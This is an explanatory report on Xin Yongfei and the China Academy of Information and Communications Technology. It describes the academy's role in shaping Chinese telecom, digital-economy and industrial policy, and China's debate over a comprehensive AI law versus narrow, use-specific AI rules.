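# Xin Yongfei of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

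## What is the institute that Xin Yongfei directs, and how does its work reach policymakers?

Xin Yongfei (辛勇飞) directs the Policy and Economics Research Institute (政策与经济研究所) of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, or CAICT (中国信息通信研究院). CAICT is a research body in Beijing under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the internet industry in China. CAICT helps to draft many of the ministry's plans and rules, so the head of its policy institute is close to the making of Chinese technology policy. Xin's directorship is hard to confirm from public sources. *Xin Yongfei*, a 2017 speaker biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists Xin as vice director.

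### A research body under a ministry

CAICT dates from 1957. In an English profile published by GSA, an association of mobile-equipment suppliers, it describes itself as a research institute "directly under" MIIT. Such a body is called a 事业单位 in Chinese, usually translated as "public institution". The state sets up and supervises these bodies, but they are neither government departments nor companies. CAICT can study a problem, propose wording and test equipment, but the ministry holds the legal power to issue rules.

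In its 2021 guide to its services, *产品服务导册*, CAICT counted 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry-level ones for which it had led drafting support since 2013. Nine of the 17 came from the State Council, China's cabinet, and the other eight from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. Of the ministry-level documents, 49 were issued jointly by several ministries. Their subjects included 5G, the industrial internet, rural digitalisation, nuisance calls and telecom fraud. The phrase "led drafting support" (牵头支撑起草) does not specify how much of any final text CAICT wrote. The count is also CAICT's own, from a brochure that advertises its services.

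Besides working for MIIT and advising on national policy, CAICT sells help to the local governments and companies that have to carry that policy out. Its *新基建产品手册* (April 2020) offered them research and support for "new infrastructure", the official label for 5G networks, data centres, the industrial internet and similar projects. The manual came out a month after the party's top leadership had called for faster construction of these projects.

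The academy also has influence through testing. *Profile* (2018), by New America, a Washington think tank that follows Chinese technology policy, describes CAICT as a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials. The trials ran through a group that MIIT had set up with the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. CAICT experts had also contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and the academy was one of the outside technical organisations licensed to take part in security reviews of network products under that law.

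More recently, CAICT has also tested AI models. Its report on China's digital economy, *中国数字经济发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), uses the results to compare the best Chinese and American models. In these tests, the Chinese models' deficit in reasoning shrank from 11.16 points in December 2024 to 3.5 points in mid-July 2025.

### Where the institute fits

Xin directs CAICT's policy and economics institute, one of several research institutes at the academy. It is sometimes called a "department" in English, as in his ITU biography. The biography also mentions research projects for NDRC and MIIT, which shows that these two bodies request this kind of work. The institute's own output is otherwise difficult to separate from the academy's, because CAICT's reports often appear under the academy's name alone. CAICT's 2021 guide lists policy, economics, law, technology and intellectual property among the academy's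 fields, but it groups services by subject rather than by the unit that provides them.

The same difficulty affects the Internet Law Research Center (互联网法律研究中心), the CAICT unit closest to Xin's legislative interests. New America calls it one of CAICT's subordinate arms and does not place it inside the policy institute. The Center also has ties to industry. *Caict*, an author page at the bookseller Porchlight Books, introduces it together with Tencent Research Institute, the internet company Tencent's policy research unit, apparently as co-authors of a book. Overlap in subject is not enough reason to credit Xin's institute with the Center's publications.

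### From a study to a plan

CAICT's policy work usually begins when a ministry or planning agency that is preparing a policy asks for a study. If the study leads to a document, CAICT staff may help draft it. The ministry then settles the text with other departments and, for larger plans, obtains the State Council's consent before publishing. A statute must also pass the national legislature. Once a plan or law is in force, CAICT helps write the technical standards, run the trials and explain the policy to companies and the public.

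Most of these steps can be seen in mobile networks. CAICT's guide lists 4G and 5G among the subjects of the documents it helped to draft, and by mid-2018 the academy had guided 5G equipment through a third phase of trials. In November 2026, with the State Council's approval, MIIT, NDRC and the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued a plan for a "new-generation communications network". According to the Economic Information Daily's *新一代通信网建设路线图出炉* (2026), the plan calls for 5G-Advanced (an upgrade of 5G) and 10-gigabit fibre to be in use in key areas by 2030, and for a low-orbit satellite internet system to be largely complete by then. Construction of 6G networks is to start "at an appropriate time".

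Du Ying, deputy head of CAICT's Wireless and Mobile Communications Research Institute, was one of the experts who explained the plan in the newspaper. Du said that China had built up more than 300 key 6G technologies and was running a second phase of trials. Du added that the plan would prepare for a third phase, in which companies develop pre-commercial equipment and engineers test whole networks. The plan therefore draws on existing research and trials as well as preparing for new ones.

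The Economic Information Daily attributed the plan to the three government bodies but did not say who wrote it, so the case doesn't establish whether CAICT helped draft it. CAICT's record makes some involvement likely, but an expert who explains a policy has not necessarily helped to write it. Du also works in a different institute from Xin, so the case shows how the academy operates but reveals little about Xin.

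Staff can also move from CAICT to MIIT. Yu Xiaohui, until recently CAICT's president, became a vice minister there in September 2026. *余晓晖出任工信部副部长* (2026), from the telecommunications news site C114, listed Yu among the ministry's leaders at a meeting on September 18. Xinhua's *国务院任免国家工作人员* (2026) reported the formal State Council appointment two days later. *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026), in the People's Posts and Telecommunications News, includes a CV that lists Yu's earlier posts as president and deputy party secretary of CAICT. Neither Xinhua nor the newspaper named a successor at the academy.

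Yu soon began speaking for the ministry on subjects the academy studies. Zhou (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*, reported that Yu, speaking at a Beijing trade fair on September 23, called for the industry to prepare early for AI's effects on communications networks. Yu also urged systematic construction of the new-generation network, low-orbit satellite internet and a better layout of international land and sea links. All three appear in the plan that MIIT and its partners issued two months later. Yu did not necessarily bring them from CAICT, since a plan of this size was probably well advanced by September. But the ministry now has a vice minister who knows firsthand what the academy's institutes can produce, which may matter more to Xin's institute than any single commission.

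### Publishing for policymakers

CAICT also reaches officials through public reports. Several party and state bodies compete to set the direction of Chinese technology policy, and New America saw the white papers as helping MIIT claim a role in fields such as blockchain and AI. Senior CAICT staff wrote articles with the same function, presenting the ministry's view of an industry or technology.

The academy's yearly review of internet law goes back at least to a 2017 edition. CAICT's *互联网法律白皮书（2018 年）* (2018) built on that edition and covered a year of legislation in China and abroad. It divided Chinese internet law into online information services, network security and the management of online society. CAICT saw governments abroad tightening personal data protection, adding rules for cross-border data and demanding more control of online content. The academy judged that China's internet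 law framework had "initially taken shape" and urged legislators to complete it.

By March 2026, CAICT considered the framework for regulating digital technology basically complete and in a phase of routine revision, according to its digital-economy report. AI featured prominently in the report. CAICT pointed to the duty to label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and to the registration of large models and recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator. These are separate rules for particular uses of AI, rather than a single statute on the whole field.

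### One economy, two sizes

The same report estimates the size of China's digital economy, the kind of work for which CAICT is best known. CAICT has published this series for 11 years, and it put the digital economy at 59.2 trillion yuan in 2024, or 43.8% of gross domestic product (GDP). The report names only the academy, though Xin's institute would be an obvious candidate for such work. CAICT also states that the estimates are academic research, not official government statistics, a qualification that is easily lost when people repeat the figures.

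Zou (2026), in *The Impact of China's Digital Economy Development on Value-Added Tax*, a study for a think tank at Peking University's HSBC Business School, estimates that the digital economy was worth 31.5 trillion yuan in 2024, or 23.4% of GDP. That is 27.7 trillion yuan less than CAICT's estimate for the same year. Zou's estimate for 2025 is higher, at 34.4 trillion yuan, or 24.5% of GDP, so comparing it with CAICT's 2024 figure would understate the gap. Both 2024 estimates imply a GDP of roughly 135 trillion yuan, so they differ because they count different things as digital.

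CAICT's definition has four parts. The first is the information and communications technology (ICT) sector, which covers electronics manufacturing, telecommunications, software and internet services. The second is the extra output and efficiency that other industries gain from digital technology, "including but not limited to" smart manufacturing, connected vehicles and the platform economy. The third is digital governance, such as online public services. The fourth is the activities that turn data into something of value, such as collecting, labelling and trading it. Zou uses only the first two parts and measures the second by a narrow rule.

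Zou's rule has two components. One is the output attributable to an industry's investment in ICT equipment and software. The other is a share of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. For a given industry and year, Zou calculates the productivity component as

$$\Delta V_{\text{digital}} = \Delta V \times s \times 0.17 \times p$$

where $\Delta V$ is the rise in the industry's real value added (its output minus the inputs it buys), $s$ is the share of that growth due to productivity, and $p$ adjusts for prices. The factor 0.17 comes from earlier work by the economists Cai Yuezhou and Niu Xinxing. It means that 83% of productivity growth outside the ICT sector does not count as digital at all.

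Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry's value added grows by 6%, or 100 million yuan, and prices don't change. Its stock of ICT capital is worth 4% of its value added and grows by 15%. That contributes 0.04 × 15% = 0.6 percentage points of growth, a tenth of the total, so Zou's method counts 10 million yuan as digital. If productivity accounts for 40% of the growth, the formula adds 100 × 0.40 × 0.17 = 6.8 million. In total, 16.8 million of the 100 million yuan counts as part of the digital economy. Zou starts from an estimate for 2003 and adds each year's increment.

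For 2024, this method gives 14.6 trillion yuan of digital output inside the ICT sector and 16.9 trillion outside it. CAICT's total is larger, and most of the difference must come from how much of the rest of the economy it counts as digital. A bigger ICT sector alone could not explain the difference, because the sector's value added would have to be 42.3 trillion yuan. CAICT puts the sector's entire revenue at 35.5 trillion, and value added is normally well below revenue.

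The two estimates agree much more closely on growth than on size. CAICT estimates that the digital economy grew by 9.7% in 2024, without adjusting for inflation, and Zou's figures imply 9.3%. Officials would reach the same conclusion from either estimate about whether the digital economy is growing faster than GDP. But the choice of definition nearly doubles the share of the economy that digital policy appears to affect, and the larger number is better for the ministry to which CAICT belongs.

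## What posts has Xin held, and what policy work came with them?

Xin was a vice director of CAICT's policy institute by 2017, according to an ITU speaker biography from that year, which also lists Xin as a senior engineer. It does not include Xin's education or the year Xin joined the academy. Xin became the institute's director no earlier than late May 2018.

"Senior engineer" (usually 高级工程师 in Chinese) is a professional grade, not a management post, and ranks roughly with associate professor. The next grade up, 正高级工程师, appears in the published CV of Yu Xiaohui, the CAICT president who moved to MIIT in 2026. English biographies often use "senior engineer" for both grades, so Xin's exact grade in 2017 is uncertain.

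Xin became director of the institute no earlier than 21 May 2018, when China Daily's *Golden online era dawns for cloud, big data, AI* (2018) quoted Lu Chuncong (鲁春丛) as director. Another director may have served between Lu and Xin. The date of Xin's appointment is unconfirmed, and so is whether Xin still held the post in late 2026.

### Seats on expert groups

In 2017 Xin also belonged to three expert bodies. One was an advisory group on "communication business and management", part of MIIT's Communications Science and Technology Committee. Chinese ministries use such committees to consult specialists in companies, universities and research institutes. Members may comment on a draft plan or a technical choice, but the ministry decides.

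The group's name suggests that it dealt with how telecoms companies operate and how the state supervises them. Much of that supervision rests on the Telecommunications Regulations, which the State Council issued in 2000. According to a profile of China's telecoms sector by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the regulations cover operating licences, limits on foreign investment, connections between rival networks, prices, and the allocation of radio frequencies and telephone numbers. Xin's group may have advised on any of these, but the biography gives no details of its work.

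Xin also sat on an expert advisory group on internet applications. ITU did not name the group's parent body, which may have been the same MIIT committee. Xin's remaining seat was on the equipment-manufacturing technology committee of the China Institute of Communications, a learned society for telecoms specialists. A seat there is a sign of professional standing but gives no say over government decisions.

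### Three policies for industry

ITU credited Xin with taking part in policymaking on Made in China 2025, Internet Plus and the integration of manufacturing with the internet. The State Council issued the main documents for all three between May 2015 and May 2016.

Made in China 2025 came first. *中国制造业走向2025*, a report by IBM's Institute for Business Value and CCID, another research institute under MIIT, described the plan's aim as turning China from a large manufacturing country into a strong one, mainly through innovation. The report found that Chinese manufacturers faced rising production costs, spent too little on research and still organised production in traditional ways. In response, the plan concentrated support on ten priority industries, including information technology, robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles.

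In September 2016, Huai Jinpeng, then an MIIT vice minister, told the central government's website, 中国政府网 (2016), that the plan was the first for the real economy (the production of goods and services, as opposed to finance) to extend across more than one five-year plan.

Internet Plus was a broader policy to bring internet technology into existing industries and public services. Premier Li Keqiang introduced the term in the government's work report in March 2015. In July, the State Council issued detailed guidance covering eleven fields, including manufacturing, farming, finance, logistics and AI.

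The May 2016 guidance on manufacturing and the internet joined the two earlier policies. It encouraged manufacturers and internet companies to build shared online platforms for research, production and new businesses. The overlap was obvious at the time, and in the same interview the host asked Huai why the government needed another document after issuing so many. Huai began his answer by calling manufacturing the mainstay of any country's economy.

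Xin's role in these policies is much less clear. ITU's wording, "participated in the policy making area", could refer to a background study, drafting, or later measures to carry out a plan. Any work Xin did on the main texts would have ended by May 2016, but work on follow-up measures could have continued after that.

CAICT's own record makes some involvement by Xin plausible. Its 2021 guide includes "manufacturing power" (制造强国) among the subjects on which the academy had supported official drafting since 2013. Made in China 2025 was the first ten-year programme under that strategy. The guide also lists "mass entrepreneurship and innovation" (双创), the policy behind the shared platforms in the 2016 guidance. But it does not name the staff who did the work, and CAICT was not the only institute advising MIIT; CCID also lists research for government decisions among its main businesses. Xin can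 reasonably be called a contributor to these policies, but there is no basis for crediting Xin with writing any of them.

### An industrial-policy background

In 2017, Xin researched the development of the information and communications industry, high-technology industry policy, and the "integration of the informatization and industrialization", the official term for spreading information technology through industry. According to the Japanese ministry's profile, China set up MIIT in March 2008 to speed up this integration. Xin was therefore working on a subject central to the ministry well before AI law became a major subject.

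None of the three fields is law, and the biography mentions no work on data protection, competition or online platforms. The closest link to regulation is the seat on the communications business and management group. The three policies set goals and offer support to encourage companies to adopt a technology, whereas platform and AI rules usually limit what companies may do with it. Someone with Xin's background might ask early on whether a new rule would slow adoption, but only Xin's later statements can show whether that happened.

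In the 2018 article, Xin's colleague Lu told China Daily that the digital economy was moving from rapid growth towards a balance of quantity and quality. In Yicai Global's *Quickening China’s Digital Infrastructure Building a Bit Can Boost Economy, Experts Say* (2021), another colleague, the institute's deputy chief engineer Wei Liurong, defined digital infrastructure broadly, covering the basic facilities that allow the whole economy and society to use digital technology. Other experts in the article wanted construction to run slightly ahead of demand, but in stages, so that local governments did not take on risky new debt.

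## What has Xin contributed to, and said about, internet, platform and AI law?

Searches under Xin's name found no speech, signed article or interview on internet, platform or AI law, and no record of Xin advising on a particular law. Xin may still have spoken or written about these subjects, because the searches did not check individual forums such as CAICT's annual ICT outlook meeting and the China Internet Conference.

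CAICT staff have a visible part in the debate over whether China should pass a single, comprehensive AI law. Cheng Ying (程莹), a senior engineer at the academy, helped write one of the unofficial drafts.

### How China regulates AI without an AI law

By mid-2026 China had not passed such a statute. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the alternative as a "small-incision" approach, in which regulators write a narrow rule for one technology or use and add others as new risks appear. The internet regulator began with recommendation algorithms in 2022, then covered synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023 and generative AI that August.

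The newer rules are narrower still, and one of their targets is the AI companion, which *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes as a chatbot built for personalised and emotionally intense conversation. Some large Chinese platforms suspended their human-like role-play agents while they reviewed how the new requirements affected them, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

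Financial regulators, meanwhile, were drafting guidelines for banks and insurers that would forbid training on personal information, require a firm's risk control committee to approve high-risk uses, and make firms file their external model deployments with the internet regulator. The argument for writing separate rules is roughly that a risk committee makes sense in a bank but would do little for a lonely teenager talking to a chatbot.

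In October 2025, legislators also took up an amendment adding AI to the Cybersecurity Law, the basic law on online security. An reported in *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom* that the AI provisions covered support for basic research, better infrastructure, stronger ethical standards and tighter safety regulation. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) added that the amendment revised legal liabilities and brought the law closer to the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law on personal data. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

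The amendment wrote the state's general aims for AI into a national statute, but it did not set detailed duties for developers or settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. CMS, an international law firm, therefore still says in its guide *AI laws and regulation in China* that the country has no dedicated AI law.

The government had once seemed closer to an AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft among the bills it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. The 2025 plan dropped the bill and called only for progress on legislation for AI's "healthy development", which a set of smaller measures could satisfy.

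Drafting an AI law was back on the agenda in 2026. *中國人工智能立法*, a June essay in the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, treated it as settled that China would step up research on AI legislation and then begin drafting a law. That commitment did not specify how much the law would cover or when it would pass.

### The unofficial drafts and Cheng Ying's part

While the official bill stalled, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own model law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English version. The model law centers on a "negative list" of risky AI activities. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list, but would only have to register other AI activities.

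The scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, followed in March 2024. Zhang and Yang wrote it with a drafting group that included Cheng. It sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse of AI tools. It would let companies train models on copyrighted material in most cases and protect intellectual property in content that people make with AI's help. The draft also gives special attention to "critical AI" and sets penalties for non-compliance, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

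Neither draft has official standing. Cheng's name on the second shows that someone at CAICT worked on a full AI statute, but it does not make the text a CAICT proposal or indicate what Xin thinks of it.

Cheng also contributed to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a journal symposium in which Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues discussed whether an AI law was necessary and feasible. The editors wrote that the drafts had helped make support for legislation the mainstream view among scholars, though scholars still disagreed about the law's aims, structure and specific rules. The choice of contributors may have made that consensus look slightly stronger than it was, because at least three of the eight, including Cheng, had helped write the scholars' draft, and Zhou Hui had led work on the model law.

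### One statute or many rules?

Supporters of separate rules mainly cite speed. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (2025), Shen Wei and Chenxu Anli (陈徐安黎) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University list fast response as one strength of rules written for particular uses. They also hope that such rules will influence other countries and, through them, international law. But their paper is about international law, and their praise for quick rules does not mean they oppose a statute.

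Separate rules also let the government experiment. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that regulators of autonomous driving and financial AI started with local pilots, revised the rules as they learned, and then turned the results into national standards. Shenzhen, for instance, has had its own regulation on self-driving cars since August 2022. When a car is at fault, the driver is liable if there is one, and the owner or manager is liable if the car is fully driverless. The owner or manager can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

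Shenzhen's rules, though, apply only in Shenzhen. In China Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), an expert surnamed Zhang said there was a gap in the law on accidents involving autonomous vehicles and argued that liability, ethics and rights protection needed "a unified legal approach".

Courts have filled some of the gaps. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose voice a company had cloned with AI, on the ground that listeners could still recognise whose voice it was. But a Chinese judgment doesn't bind other courts as precedent does in England or the United States. Zhang therefore asked whether such rulings could serve as universal rules. Yan, a judge in the same article, was more positive about case law and saw it as a foundation for later legislation. The two positions are reasonably compatible, since courts can try out an answer and the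 legislature can then make it general.

Wang Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues more broadly in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that China's AI provisions are spread across many laws with no common purpose, so some conduct escapes regulation while other conduct falls under two sets of rules. Wang thinks lawmakers have become stuck trading off efficiency, safety and innovation. Wang proposes a dedicated AI law whose purpose is trust, on the theory that law works by giving people stable expectations of each other. The law would set requirements for trustworthy algorithms, data, actors and governance.

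The complaint about gaps and overlaps is more persuasive than the remedy. Making trust the shared purpose may help judges and officials interpret unclear provisions, but regulators would still have to decide how much safety testing justifies delaying a product by a year.

A stronger reason for a statute is that ministries have limited power. China's Legislation Law reserves the basic rules of civil law for statutes, so a ministry cannot create a general system of liability for AI accidents. It also cannot add a copyright exception for training data to the Copyright Law, as the scholars' draft would in effect do. Where no higher law covers the conduct, a ministry's rule can generally impose a fine of no more than 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large AI company. Separate statutes could solve each of these problems, so the argument supports legislation by the legislature more than it supports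 one big law.

Many of the proposals combine the two approaches. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* (2024), Xu Wei and Zhang Limei of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications drew on the European Union's AI Act to recommend a statute with general provisions for all AI, specific ones for particular uses, and supervision that varies by setting. They also wanted a clear minimum standard for safety, partly to keep lawmakers from treating everything as a security matter and holding back industry. Wang Yi's law also includes grading by risk and adaptation to particular uses.

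The 二十一世紀 essay accepts that an AI law is coming but objects to building it around a list of public worries. People lump together discrimination, privacy, unclear liability, lost jobs and loss of human control, and then call for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. The essay argues that a law written this way would treat AI as one uniform thing and ignore differences in what systems can do and where people use them.

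The essay traces many of the risks to a single mismatch, between the qualities named by the two characters of 智能, the Chinese word for "intelligence". Roughly, 能 is the capacity to do things and 智 is the understanding to do them well. An example might be an assistant that can transfer money but can't recognise a fraudulent instruction. The law's task would be to match both qualities to the job at hand. This is an attractive way to think about risk, but a regulator would need a way to measure the mismatch before writing a rule about it.

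Officials seem to be leaning towards a selective approach to AI law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April on an article by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. MLex read the article as setting new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking. The commission helps prepare national legislation, so the article deserves more weight than another academic proposal. But it doesn't bind the commission, and a "tailored" approach could still produce either a short framework law or several separate laws.
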